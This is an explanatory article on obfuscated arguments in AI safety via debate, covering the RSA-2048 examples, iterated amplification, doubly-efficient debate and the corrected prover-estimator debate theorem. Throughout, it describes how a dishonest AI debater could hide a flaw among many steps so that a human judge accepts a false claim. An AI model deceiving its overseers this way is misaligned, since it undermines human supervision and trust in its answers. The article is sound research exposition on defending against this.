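The same argument about 91 would be easy to refute. A composite number has a prime factor no larger than its square root, so the debaters only need to consider numbers up to 9. The dishonest debater might claim that there is no factor from 2 to 3, from 4 to 5, from 6 to 7, or from 8 to 9. Only the claim about 6 to 7 is false, and anyone can check that by dividing 91 by 7.

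The square root of RSA-2048 has about 309 digits. If each split halves the remaining possibilities, about a thousand splits leave a single candidate, which the judge could test by division. But the honest debater has to choose the correct side at every split, and anyone who could do that reliably could factor RSA-2048. Both debaters know from the primality test that the dishonest conclusion is false, but neither knows which interval contains a factor.

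Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would cause trouble in a real debate, because the two arguments look so different. The honest debater could explain that checking the proof of a primality test is much easier than factoring. Failing to find a mistake in the proof is therefore good evidence that there isn't one, while failing to find a factor of RSA-2048 is hardly evidence at all, since nobody would expect to find one. A judge who understood this could refuse to accept arguments that depend on failed searches for factors. Barnes and Christiano thought practical cases would be harder to tell apart, and pointed out that people have believed some incorrect proofs for years.

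### Whether factoring was still hard in late 2026

The example works only if neither debater can factor the number. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, and AI systems produced several results in this area in the second half of 2026. Infobae's *Rumores de un avance clave de la Inteligencia Artificial en criptografía* (2026) reports that Steve Weis, an engineer at Anthropic, used the company's AI, Claude, to factor a 270-digit number in September. It also cites an MIT Technology Review estimate that factoring a 617-digit number, of the kind used in standard RSA keys, would take longer than the age of the universe with current algorithms.

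In November, Google published a paper by its AI system Cogentic that claims a better upper limit on the time factoring takes. If the proof is correct, it improves on a result from 1992. According to Exame's *Sem ajuda humana, IA do Google pode ter batido marca matemática* (2026), mathematicians already expected the best practical method to scale about this well, but could not prove it without relying on unproved assumptions. When that article was written, Google had not released the files that would let a computer check the proof. Even the claimed limit grows faster than any polynomial, and the paper doesn't show a way to break RSA in practice.

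The situation was less certain in early December. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, reported that US agencies said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems in use. The agencies did not name a broken algorithm, and guidance from the National Security Agency (NSA) suggested 3,072-bit RSA as a possible stopgap. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, took the guidance to mean that 256-bit elliptic curves, a different kind of cryptography, were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought, and considered that RSA might be fine for now. On the evidence available by December 4, thezvi concluded in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* that "cracked" was the wrong word for what had happened.

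Factoring RSA-2048 was therefore still intractable by any published method, though AI companies had unpublished results. Whether an argument is obfuscated depends on what the debaters can compute. If somebody found a fast factoring method, the honest debater could name a factor and win, and the dishonest debater would need a different hard problem.

### Problems that resemble obfuscation

A dishonest debater might know where the flaw is and hope that the opponent misses it. Robert Moses, who knew which phrases in his laws gave him power, did this to the legislators who passed them. A reader asked Brown-Cohen and Irving about this case, and Irving replied that their work assumes two debaters with the same heuristics, such as two copies of one model. He wrote that if the opponent can also see the other debater's thoughts or context, hiding a flaw from them should be impossible. He added that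 this would not hold if one debater were a stronger or very different model, and that any result of this kind needs some guarantee that "B knows what A knows".

Two debaters that are copies of each other can still know different things. One copy could privately pick two large primes, multiply them and present only the product, and the other would have no feasible way to recover the primes. Seeing the first copy's working would reveal the primes, but it would not help against an obfuscated argument, because the working doesn't show where the flaw is.

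Ambiguity is also a separate problem from obfuscation. In the debate that depended on two meanings of "the iceberg", the honest debater knew where the trick was. The logic example has no ambiguous terms, so its author can commit to every word under cross-examination without making the flaw easier to find.

A judge may also choose the wrong side because a debater is charming or confident, or because the judge is biased. When another reader asked about judges who systematically rate negative-sounding claims as improbable, Irving suggested a way to separate such failures from failures of the debate itself. Debate is a shortcut for evaluating a very large tree, so one can ask what would happen if people judged every branch instead. If they would still reach the wrong answer, the problem is in their judgments. In the logic example, checking every leaf would expose the false one, but a careful,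 unbiased judge can get every leaf they check right and still miss the flaw because they can't check them all.

Length does not make an argument obfuscated either. Levent Alpöge and Claude's November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, has 17 million lines of code. According to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*, two independent groups announced full confidence in the proof the day after its release. The proof is written in a language that lets a computer check each step, so the software would have identified any step that did not follow.

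Barnes and Christiano make a similar point about debate. With enough computing power to check every step, no clever protocol is necessary, because the debaters can write out their whole arguments and a model trained to imitate a human can look for flaws. An argument too long to check this way may still be safe if the debaters can tell which part of it is wrong. In the 2025 comment, Barnes said this was the difference, apart from size, between the two arguments about RSA-2048. Debaters who know enough mathematics can quickly tell whether a lemma about primality testing is correct, but they can't tell from that knowledge which interval contains a factor.

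## Why a judge cannot tell an obfuscated argument from an honest one

Obfuscated arguments would do little harm if judges could recognise and reject them. Barnes and Christiano couldn't see a way to do this, because some honest arguments look the same to a judge.

They assume that some true conclusions need long arguments if a layperson has to be able to check every step. These arguments are conjunctive, which means that the whole argument fails if any one step is false. Suppose Alice is honest and defends a true conclusion with such an argument, while Bob dishonestly argues against her. He can't point to a false step because there isn't one, so he claims that there is a mistake somewhere but the argument is too long for him to find it.

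Now suppose Alice is dishonest and her argument is obfuscated. Bob is honest and knows that her conclusion is false, but he doesn't know which step is wrong. He can only say that there is a mistake somewhere and that the argument is too long for him to find it.

In both debates the judge has a long argument, Alice's assurance that a mistake is unlikely, and Bob's warning that one is likely. Siding with Alice lets obfuscated arguments win, but siding with Bob makes it impossible to win with a long honest argument.

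The same thing happens with RSA-2048. The honest debater says the number must have a factor either below or above X, but can't say which. The dishonest debater can reply that one of the two parts of the primality proof is wrong, but can't say which either.

Checking a few steps barely helps the judge, because almost all the steps in an obfuscated argument are correct, as they all are in an honest one. Suppose the argument is a tree with 1,024 leaves, one of which is false if the argument is obfuscated and none if it is honest. If a judge who thinks the two cases equally likely checks 20 random leaves and finds no error, the probability that the argument is honest rises from 50% to only 50.5%. To reach 90%, the judge would have to check about 910 leaves without finding an error. Li and colleagues later proved that choosing the leaves more cleverly doesn't solve this problem if the judge can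 only ask whether each one is true or false.

### How long an honest argument gets

This matters because honest debaters cannot always keep their arguments short. Barnes and Christiano published two partial honest trees to compare with the dishonest ones. One already had around 30 nodes with less than half of the tree expanded. The debaters hardly disagreed about the leaves, and the largest gap was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%.

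A dishonest critic needs only a small doubt about each step to cast serious doubt on a conclusion. If an argument has 17 independent steps and each has a 96% chance of being true, the chance that all are true is only 50%. The critic can therefore accept that every step is probably right and still say that the conclusion is no better than a coin toss.

The judge then has to choose between two probabilities that are both close to 100%. Suppose the honest debater gives a leaf claim a 99.9% chance of being true and the dishonest debater gives it 96%. Under a logarithmic scoring rule like the one the team used, the honest debater gains about 0.04 points if the claim is true and loses about 3.7 if it is false. A judge has to be about 98.9% sure of the claim before the honest debater has the better expected score. Barnes and Christiano reported that their judges would often need to be at least 99%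 confident, and thought this was probably too much to ask.

The other honest tree, about the three icebergs, had more than 20 nodes, and only one branch had reached a leaf. Barnes and Christiano noted that the honest debater would probably lose if the judge had to rule on one particular node, because the tree's writer hadn't thought enough about which Wikipedia quotes could support it. The debater would have to rebuild that part around all the forces on the iceberg, including gravity and buoyancy in both water and air.

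A textbook can explain the iceberg question in a paragraph because its readers accept its account of displacement. An honest debater can't rely on the judge to accept the same account, since the opponent may dispute any sentence and the judge has no reason to trust either side.

Two unfinished trees are weak evidence that no short argument exists. The same group wrote both, and a better writer might have found a shorter argument. But the premise only requires that some questions have no short argument, and it becomes more plausible as questions get harder. The claim that judges can't tell obfuscated arguments from honest ones is also unproven. Barnes and Christiano looked for a distinguishing feature and didn't find one that held up. Several people have since suggested others.

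### Telling the critic to find the mistake

The rules of Irving and colleagues require, roughly, that Bob find the mistake or concede. He needs only one flaw to win, but he has to show it to the judge. Against an obfuscated argument he can do no better than guess at random, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind document.

Barnes gave Filan an example of how unreasonable the demand can be. A debater claims that RSA-2048 has no factors and cites the opponent's inability to name any as evidence. The number does have factors, but the opponent can't find them.

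A fairer rule would require Bob to find the mistake only if a competent critic should be able to. Alice would then have to convince the judge that any mistake in her argument would be easy to find. Barnes and Christiano gave several reasons why an honest Alice might fail. Mistakes in her argument may be hard to find, or she may not know whether they are. She may also know that they are easy to find only because she has seen many similar arguments, which she cannot show the judge.

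The rules can also put the burden on Alice. Brown-Cohen and colleagues do this in their 2025 protocol, and accept that it will reject true arguments that small errors could overturn, along with false ones.

### Debating whether the argument is suspicious

A reader of the 2020 post suggested that the honest debater start a new debate about whether the opponent's argument is obfuscated. One of the researchers agreed that this was the obvious next step but doubted it would work. The dishonest debater only has to make the argument look acceptable to the judge, and an expert may find it suspicious without being able to explain why.

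Suppose two physicists disagree about whether to solve a problem by tracking energy or by adding up forces. The honest one knows from solving many problems that adding up forces usually gets messy, and says so, but the dishonest one replies that in their experience adding up forces works better. The judge hasn't solved any such problems, so they can't use their own experience to tell who is right.

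In principle, recursive debate could settle this too. Barnes explained to Filan that the honest debater could state how well the energy approach had done on each half of all past problems, and the opponent could challenge either figure. But a trained model keeps only its rules of thumb, not a record of how each one performed on each piece of training data. The debate about suspicion would therefore require another search that neither debater can carry out.

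### Banning some kinds of argument

Judges could refuse to hear certain kinds of argument. Barnes suggested to Filan that monitors could watch debates for anything dubious, and that developers could ban styles of rhetoric they considered harmful. Such a ban would be enough to handle the factoring example.

A ban on obfuscated arguments about physics is harder to write. These arguments are long, complicated and conjunctive, but Barnes and Christiano found that honest arguments can be too. A ban on every argument that a single error could overturn would exclude the obfuscated ones, and later protocols use a version of this idea. But such a ban would also stop honest debaters from making arguments of that kind.

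A more selective ban might be possible. A commenter on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* noted that an obfuscated argument has to spread the chance of error thinly over many leaves. This is easy with prime factors but may be hard on most subjects, and debaters may be able to tell when it is hard. The commenter proposed trying to build an obfuscated argument about a primality test to see what makes it difficult. If such arguments are possible only in circumstances that people can recognise, judges could apply the ban there and trust long arguments elsewhere.

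Another possible rule is that debaters must argue using the reasoning that led them to their belief. A dishonest debater who invents subclaims to support a fixed answer would break this rule, but so would many honest debaters. Barnes and Christiano noted that people use tricks and shortcuts when they think, and in a debate they have to justify each shortcut or do without it. A physicist who sees at a glance that the water level won't change has to argue for it with dozens of claims about weight and displacement.

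### More time and planted questions

Another participant in the discussion of the commenter's idea suggested giving Bob more resources than Alice and checking whether the verdict changes. This should work for tasks such as finding the best product or the shortest route, where a bit more effort usually turns up a slightly better answer. It fails for factoring because there is no partial progress, so Bob could spend ten times as long on RSA-2048 and still have nothing to show the judge.

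*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* also describes a way for Bob to test whether Alice can answer the kind of question her argument depends on. He picks two large primes, multiplies them, and asks a copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate whether the product has a factor in a certain range. Bob knows the answer because he chose the primes. If the copy confidently says there is no factor in that range, he reveals one and wins.

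For this to work, Bob must be able to create questions with a hidden answer, and Alice must be unable to tell them from the questions that come up in real debates. The post gives a case where he can't create such questions. A cryptographic hash function turns any input into an output that nobody can predict without computing it. Suppose the question is whether some string w, combined with a given string x, produces an output of all zeros. Bob can't plant a solution, because finding a pair that works is too hard for him. If the question may name any target output, however, he can start from the answer by picking x and w, computing the output and using it as the target.

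A reader raised the different objection that the fresh copy could say it doesn't know. That would count against Alice only if Bob's question were about as hard as hers, and the reply was that nobody knew how to state this condition usefully.

### Writing the whole argument out

The solution that works is to make both debaters write out their entire arguments in language the judge can understand, as a reader suggested in a comment on Barnes and Christiano's post. Each debater would read the other's text and quote any contradictory or unsupported passage. Bob could check every step instead of guessing which branch to follow. A dishonest Alice could never finish writing her argument if she had to go through all the possible factors of RSA-2048.

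*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) makes the same point about debate in general. Expanding the whole debate would show that an obfuscated argument is false, and the only obstacle to doing so is limited computing power.

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues turned the idea into a formal protocol. Alice writes out every step of her reasoning, Bob points to one he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks that step. The number of human judgments stays fixed no matter how long the reasoning is. But Alice must be able to produce all of the reasoning in steps that a careful person could check.

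An argument that a human judge can follow may be far longer than the reasoning the AI used. Computer scientists generally assume that one kind of computer can imitate another with at most a polynomial slowdown. If human judgment and the AI's reasoning are both computations, the argument for the judge should be only polynomially longer. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* accepts this but notes that a polynomial can still be enormous. If the length of the argument grows as the cube of the length of the AI's reasoning, a thousand steps become a billion. A language model might also answer with a quick rule it learned in training, while the full justification is about as long as its training data.

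#### What the class MA contains

One of the researchers replied to the reader that writing everything out was close to how they expected to run debate in practice, but that it gave up most of the range of problems debate could solve in theory. If the debaters run in polynomial time, debate with everything written out covers the complexity class MA rather than PSPACE.

MA stands for Merlin–Arthur. Merlin is a wizard with unlimited computing power who may be lying. He sends one certificate to King Arthur, who has polynomial time and some coins to toss. A yes-or-no problem is in MA if Arthur has a checking procedure with these properties:

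- When the true answer is "yes", there is a certificate that Arthur accepts with a probability above 2/3.
- When the true answer is "no", Arthur accepts any certificate with a probability below 1/3.

The exact fractions don't matter, because Arthur can repeat the check 101 times with fresh coin tosses and go with the majority result, which makes the chance of error less than one in a thousand. In the version Brown-Cohen and colleagues use for debate, he can also ask for human judgments during the check. The certificate represents a plan or a solution, and Arthur checks the argument that it will work.

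A debater with polynomial time can write down only polynomially many steps, so any argument it can write out in full is short enough to serve as a certificate. MA contains NP, but most computer scientists think MA is much smaller than PSPACE.

It may be too hard to determine whether a given round trip through Sweden is the shortest. If Bob had unlimited computing power, he would have found a shorter route if one existed, but when his computing power is limited, his failure to find one proves little.

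Barnes and Christiano concluded that judges can trust an argument only if a random search would find any flaws in it. This requires the argument to be either small enough to search or robust, meaning that it stays correct unless many of its steps are wrong. Debate could still handle arguments too long for a person working alone, but only if those arguments were small compared with the computation used in training. Barnes and Christiano believed many important decisions don't have arguments that meet either condition.

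### What experts know but cannot write down

Barnes and Christiano believed this because people often know things they can't prove to a layperson. They thought experts can reasonably be 90% sure of an answer far more often than they can write an argument that establishes it with 90% confidence, at least when time is limited and a layperson must be able to verify every step.

The difficulty arises partly because experts reason in larger steps. A physicist can use the conservation of energy as a single step, but a layperson may need a long explanation of why it applies. The expert's trust in such a concept may also come from experience and a sense of how to use it, rather than from an argument based on simpler principles. Barnes relied on this kind of knowledge in the debate about the two pipes.

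Barnes and Christiano hypothesised that there are broadly two ways to know something, by reasoning step by step and by generalising from data. Debate is designed to check step-by-step reasoning, but a model trained on billions of examples will have a lot of knowledge that comes from generalising. It may have no human-readable argument for this knowledge in which it could find an error. Or it may have one, but be unable to convince the judge that it would have noticed an error.

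The commenter on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* also thought that learning from many examples was a central case, but was less pessimistic about it. One of the worst examples is a model that has learned to translate from text in a single language, since it can't cite any translations to support its answer. The commenter thought that even there it might be hard to construct a lie that didn't soon contradict itself, but neither side had tested this.

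Barnes told Filan about imitative generalisation, an approach meant for such knowledge. It responds to the fact that developers can train a model directly only on questions that people can answer, as *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* explains. Developers would search once for a written set of rules that people find plausible in advance and that help people predict the training data. Debaters would then not have to defend a rule of thumb from scratch in every debate.

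In Barnes's example, every husky in the training photos is standing in snow. A neural network may learn to label any snowy picture as a husky, and miss a husky on grass. A guidebook that says "snow means husky" would fit the training photos just as well as one that describes a husky as a big, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf. But people who know roughly what dogs are would find the second guidebook more plausible, even if they had never heard of huskies. They would use it to label new photos, and the model would learn from their labels.

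Nobody had a practical version in 2021. The rules for everything a large model knows would be far too long for one person to read. Barnes said the hard part was finding a form that people could understand and that was as easy to optimise as a neural network. Debate would still have a role in helping people judge such a long text.

### The same difficulty in iterated amplification

Iterated amplification starts with a model that imitates a person doing small tasks. A person then answers a harder question by giving parts of it to copies of this model, and the developers train a new model to imitate the whole team. They repeat this with the new model, so each successive model imitates a deeper tree of questions and subquestions. Barnes told Filan that debate uses a similar tree but follows only one path through it.

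Suppose the question is whether RSA-2048 is prime, and the person splits the possible factors up to its square root into 1,000 ranges. Each copy has to say whether its range contains a factor. The copies can't search their ranges, so each one's best guess is "no", which is right for 999 of the 1,000 ranges. The person combines the answers and wrongly concludes that the number is prime, even though nobody tried to deceive anyone.

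If the person had asked about a primality test instead, the copies could have answered correctly and the conclusion would have been right. With factoring, anyone who knows some cryptography can see which approach to avoid. On other questions, it may not be obvious which subquestions the model can answer. In the discussion of the 2020 post, one of the researchers said that people can't always tell a bad decomposition with a wrong answer from a good one with a right answer unless they unpack the entire tree.

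Amplification also lacks an opponent who could at least warn that something is wrong. Barnes and Christiano thought the problem might be an "important quantitative limitation" for both debate and amplification. Both methods can still help people supervise work they couldn't check alone, but the size of the arguments the methods can verify would depend on how much of the tree the developers have the resources to check.

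## Debate protocols designed to withstand obfuscation

Theorists have since designed two protocols in which an obfuscated argument should not win. In doubly-efficient debate, Alice has to write out her whole argument, so Bob can find the flaw by reading it. Prover-estimator debate still follows a single path down the argument tree, but Bob can win without knowing where the flaw is.

### Doubly-efficient debate

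The name refers to two limits on effort. An honest debater should have to do little more work than solving the problem takes, and the judge should have to do far less.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the example of a legal contract, where a misplaced comma can cost a company millions. If the contract needs 10,000 checks, Bob does all of them and a human does only the one Bob disputes. A dishonest Alice gains nothing by hiding one bad clause among 10,000, because Bob has time to read them all.

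Suppose a careful person could settle a question by working through T steps, some of which call for human judgment. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved three things about the debate:

- The honest debater needs a number of steps proportional to T log T, which is only slightly more than T.
- The number of human judgments stays the same however large T is.
- The honest debater always wins, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

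The same holds if Alice has to come up with a plan as well as defend it. She writes down the plan together with the argument that it will work, and Bob looks for a mistake in either. The theorem doesn't count the work of finding the plan.

The debaters also need thousands of human judgments, which they make by predicting what a person would say. Only the judge's questions go to real people. The proof assumes that the debaters' predictions are accurate, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether approximately correct ones would be enough. After training, nobody asks a human, and the developer trusts Alice's answer if Bob raises no objection.

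### When people disagree about a step

People often give different answers to the same question, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved a version for judgments that vary. In their example, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. Alice collects the published studies, leaves out those with clear flaws and runs the statistics. When she leaves out a study, she has to say how likely a person is to agree that it is flawed, such as 75%. If Bob disputes this number, the judge asks a sample of people whether the study is flawed. Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

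Small errors in these percentages can compound. Suppose a result stands only if a study passes 1,000 checks, and it would certainly pass each one. If Alice puts each probability at 99.9%, no single figure looks wrong, but the estimated chance of passing all 1,000 falls from 100% to about 37%.

The theorem therefore limits how sensitive the result may be to individual judgments. If no judgment changes by more than a given amount, the final probability can change by at most K times that amount. The number of human ratings grows with K², so the protocol saves effort only if K is well below the square root of T. In the example with 1,000 checks, K is about 1,000, so the protocol saves no effort.

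The constants are also large. As written, the protocol needs roughly 20 million ratings of the disputed step even when K is 1, so a practical version would have to use far fewer. The honest debater is guaranteed to win only 60% of the time, but the majority verdict over 101 debates would be right about 98% of the time.

### What giving up recursion costs

The main drawback of doubly-efficient debate is the length of the argument Alice has to write. If a model solves a problem in 1,000 steps and each step takes another 1,000 to justify to a human, she has to write a million steps.

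Recursion would reduce this to 2,000, because Alice would write out her 1,000 steps and expand only the one Bob disputes. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that obfuscation removes this saving. If neither debater knows which step is wrong, Bob has to expand all 1,000 to find it, which brings the total back to a million.

A second debater may not be necessary. For precisely defined problems, classic theorems show that a weak judge can verify the work of one powerful adviser by asking it well-chosen questions. These theorems don't hold when the work depends on human judgments that the judge can only request one at a time, which is why Brown-Cohen and colleagues needed two competing debaters.

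*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) recovers part of what was lost. One of its protocols works if the result stays the same when a small fraction of the judgments are wrong. If that fraction is 1%, the judge has to spot-check on the order of 100 judgments, however many there are. This protocol saves no effort on an argument that one wrong judgment would overturn, because the judge would have to check every judgment. Another protocol works if the source of the answers follows a simple algebraic formula, which suits a database better than a person.

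### Prover-estimator debate, step by step

Prover-estimator debate is also recursive, but Alice, the prover, picks which subclaim to debate next. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true, whereas in earlier recursive debate he had to pick the false one.

1. Alice gives her answer to the main question. Bob gives a probability that the main claim is true. Alice gets a small opening reward whose average size depends on how much probability Bob gives to her answer.
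2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into q subclaims.
3. Bob estimates the probability of each subclaim in turn. He may let an estimate depend on whether the earlier subclaims are true.
4. A program works out what Bob's new estimates imply for the current claim and compares this with his old estimate. If they differ in the direction Alice named, she wins points in proportion to the difference. If they differ in the other direction, she loses points.
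5. Alice picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim in the next round.
6. In the last round, a human judges the current claim, and the program compares the verdict with Bob's estimate in the same way.

The game is zero-sum, so Bob loses whatever Alice wins. The points at stake grow by a fixed factor each round and are largest when the human decides.

### One hidden flaw among q subclaims

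Suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten subclaims. Exactly one is false, and neither debater has any idea which. In recursive debate, Bob would have a one in ten chance of picking it.

In the new protocol he can report his uncertainty. He says the main claim is false and gives each subclaim a 1/q chance of being false, which is 10% here. He can also say that exactly one is false, so if the first is true, the second has a one in nine chance of being false, and so on, until the tenth must be false if the other nine are true. His estimates then agree with his view of the main claim, so Alice wins nothing from the comparison.

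Alice now has to find a subclaim that Bob has misjudged. Suppose she picks one and says his probability for it is too low. Nine times out of ten the subclaim is true, so Bob's estimate was off by 0.1 and she wins 0.1 times the stake. One time in ten she has picked the false one and loses 0.9 times the stake. On average she wins nothing, and she would do no better by saying "too high".

If she hides the flaw again by splitting that subclaim into ten parts, Bob gives each part a 1% chance of being false. His error on any one part gets smaller as she hides the flaw better.

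A real Alice might know slightly more than this. If she suspects that the flaw is in the fourth subclaim, for instance, she could exploit Bob's equal estimates. But Bob has access to the same model, so he can work out what Alice would do with any set of estimates. He can keep raising the estimates she can predict are too low and lowering the ones she can predict are too high, until her predictions are no better than chance. His estimates don't have to be correct, as long as Alice can't tell them from the truth.

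### Stability

An honest Alice also needs protection, because a dishonest Bob can spread small doubts across many steps. If she defends a true claim with 1,000 steps that must all hold, Bob can doubt each one by a tenth of a percentage point and still deny the conclusion. The protocol therefore guarantees her a reward only if her argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims have only a small probability of changing the verdict on the main claim.

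The formal definition uses a rule M that turns the answers to q subclaims into an answer to the main claim. A decomposition is ρ-stable if, for every ε, M's answer has at most a ρε chance of being wrong whenever each subclaim's answer has at most an ε chance of being wrong. A low ρ therefore means a stable argument. The bound must hold no matter how the errors in the subclaims' answers depend on each other.

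Suppose a drug counts as effective if more than half of its 60 trials show that it works, and 40 of them do. At least ten of those 40 would have to be wrong to change the verdict. If each has a 1% chance of being wrong, the expected number of wrong trials is 0.4, so the chance that ten or more are wrong is at most 4%. That is four times the chance of error in a single trial, so the stability is 4.

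The worst case is when errors come in groups. Suppose the 40 trials come from four laboratories, ten from each. If each laboratory has a 1% chance of getting all its trials wrong, and no two laboratories are ever wrong at the same time, the verdict is wrong exactly 4% of the time.

| Trials in favour, out of 60 | Rule | Wrong trials needed to change the verdict | Stability ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | more than half | 30 | 2 |
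| 40 | more than half | 10 | 4 |
| 31 | more than half | 1 | 31 |
| 60 | all must be in favour | 1 | 60 |

The last row shows a conjunctive argument, for which ρ is the number of steps. Mathematicians already knew ρ as fractional block sensitivity, and Li and colleagues later used this connection to prove limits on what debate can do.

### Why the stakes grow

The stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round, which makes lying unprofitable for Bob. Suppose ρ is 2 and there are three rounds of decomposition before the human decides. The opening reward is 1/16, the three rounds have stakes of 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2, and the human's decision has a stake of 1.

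Alice truthfully says the main claim is true. If Bob were honest too, she would get the full opening reward of 0.0625 and nothing afterwards. Instead, Bob says the claim has only a 20% chance of being true, which reduces her opening reward to 0.0125 on average and saves him 0.05 so far.

Alice says that Bob's estimate for the main claim is too low and gives subclaims that are all true. If Bob admits that they are true, his new estimates imply that the main claim is true as well. This differs from his old estimate by 0.8, so at a stake of 1/8 he loses 0.1.

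Bob could also keep lying. To stay consistent with an error of 80 percentage points on the main claim, he must be wrong by at least 40 points on one of the subclaims, because ρ is 2. Alice picks that subclaim. If Bob admits the truth in the second round, he loses 0.4 times 1/4, which is again 0.1. If he never admits it, his error shrinks to 20 points and then to 10, and the human finds the last claim true after Bob gave it a probability of 90%. The stake is then 1, so he also loses 0.1.

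The smallest error Bob can get away with halves each round while the stake doubles, so he loses at least 0.1 whenever he is caught, more than the 0.05 he saved. Alice gets at least 0.1125, compared with 0.0625 when Bob is honest.

### The two halves of the main theorem

The version of the theorem published in July 2026 states these points for any number of decomposition rounds, d.

**Completeness.** Suppose Alice can break the problem down in a ρ-stable way at every level and answer every subclaim correctly. Then she has an honest strategy that earns at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average, whatever Bob does and however much computing power he has.

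Soundness means that for any strategy Alice uses, Bob has a strategy that limits her average reward to a/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η. Here a is the share of questions she answers correctly, and Bob can shrink the margin η by doing more computation.

In the example above, Alice earns at least 0.0625 if she is always right. If she is wrong on a fifth of the questions, Bob can limit her to 0.05 plus the margin. Alice therefore does better by being honest, provided the margin is much smaller than the difference of 0.0125.

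Soundness holds even if Alice's argument is unstable and no one can answer her subclaims. This protects Bob against obfuscated arguments, because a dishonest Alice can choose subclaims that are too hard for both of them.

The size of the program Bob needs is a more serious limitation. The proof's upper bound on it grows with 8^q, where q is the number of subclaims. That factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten. The 60 drug trials would be far too many for a single round, so Alice would have to group them. Bob may need only a smaller program, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

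The proof also doesn't give developers a way to find Bob's strategy. It builds the strategy by repeatedly correcting his estimates, and each correction uses the true answers, which nobody has. The proof shows only that a small enough program for carrying out the strategy exists, so developers have to hope that training finds something similar.

The theorem also requires that, during training, Bob adapt to Alice's current strategy before she changes it. The result is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds. Li and colleagues point out that the soundness guarantee holds on average over many questions, and that Bob's best strategy may depend on Alice's in complicated ways. Their October 2026 protocol removes both limitations for the same class of problems.

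### The correction of the 2025 version

The 2025 preprint that introduced prover-estimator debate had an error in its main theorem, caused by the way the preprint defined stability. Three researchers who later became co-authors found and fixed the error. Forum posts from 2025, including the one in which Brown-Cohen and Irving announced the protocol, describe the older version.

The older definition required the error in the main claim to be smaller than the largest error in the subclaims. In the post's example, if Bob gives every subclaim a 90% chance of being true, he should give the main claim a higher probability, such as 95%. The higher probability is justified if his doubts about the subclaims are independent. For example, if two of three pieces of evidence are enough to establish the main claim, and each has an independent 90% chance of being right, the main claim has a 97% chance of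 being true.

But Bob might say there is a 10% chance that all three are wrong together. He still gives each piece 90%, but now the main claim also gets only 90%. He can do this with any argument that could be wrong, by doubting all the necessary subclaims at once, so ρ can never be below 1. The older definition considered only estimates that stay close to the truth whatever the earlier answers are, which excludes such doubts. The corrected version allows errors to grow by a factor of ρ per round and raises the stakes to match.

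This also affects how easily an honest debater can find a stable argument. In the 2025 post, Brown-Cohen and Irving reported a proof that stable arguments exist whenever each claim put to the human has enough independent evidence behind it. The method takes a majority vote over the evidence, as John von Neumann used majority votes in the 1950s to build reliable machines from unreliable parts. They acknowledged that someone would need a reason to believe the evidence is independent. For example, a judge who looks at three studies one by one may not notice that they all use the same faulty data.

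Under the corrected definition, majority votes of this kind don't make a conjunctive argument stable. An argument with ten steps that must all hold has a stability of 10. Deciding each step by a majority of three pieces of evidence raises that to 15, which is worse. Bob can still doubt a step by doubting two of its three pieces of evidence together.

### Whether this solves the original problem

Barnes praised the mathematics in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, but did not think it should change many minds about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for recursive methods. Barnes also found the paper's title, about avoiding obfuscation, "a bit misleading". The comment was about the older definition of stability, which ruled out any argument where errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct. The protocol therefore rejected some true conclusions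 along with the false ones, and in Barnes's view did not solve the examples from 2020. The corrected version allows such arguments, but the reward it guarantees for them can be very small.

Barnes and Christiano had asked how a judge could tell a long honest argument from an obfuscated one. Barnes pointed out in a comment that they had never denied that a judge could avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. That gives soundness but loses completeness, and Barnes had always considered completeness the difficulty.

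In the RSA-2048 example, if Alice falsely claims that the number is prime because no range contains a factor, Bob spreads his doubt over the ranges and she gains almost nothing. The protocol does less well if she truthfully claims that the number is composite and defends the primality test with a proof of 1,024 steps, splitting it in half ten times. Both halves must hold at every level, so ρ is 2, and the theorem guarantees her only 1/2,048. The recursion achieves very little here, since a judge who checked one step at random would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding a single flaw.

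A developer might make the stakes grow more slowly to increase the rewards for honesty. If they grew by a factor of 1.5, the opening reward would be about 0.012. Bob could save all of it by denying Alice's conclusion and lose only about 0.001 when the human checked the last step. Bob would then gain by lying, and Alice would be better off agreeing with him that the number is prime.

Brown-Cohen and Irving already respond in the post that stability is "required for usefulness, but not for safety." If no stable argument exists, an honest Alice may fail to earn her reward, but a dishonest one still can't gain from obfuscation. As long as Bob was playing well, developers would also know not to rely on Alice's answers if her average score stayed below 1/ρᵈ⁺¹.

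The two sides hardly disagree about what the theorem says. Irving agreed with Barnes's comment, and later said that an honest argument must be stable and compact, and that Alice must know the answers to her own subclaims. He said the last condition mattered because otherwise she could rewrite almost any problem in an algebraic form that seems to offer plenty of independent evidence, though the debaters couldn't evaluate it.

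They disagree about how much has changed. Jacob Pfau, who had worked with Irving on a safety case for debate, suggested that most people who knew about obfuscated arguments had not realised that these arguments need only be a problem for completeness. He thought the result should be significant news to those people. His point about soundness is fair, since recursive debate had no comparable guarantee for debaters with similar computing power. But Barnes is right about the 2020 examples, and the correction has not changed that.

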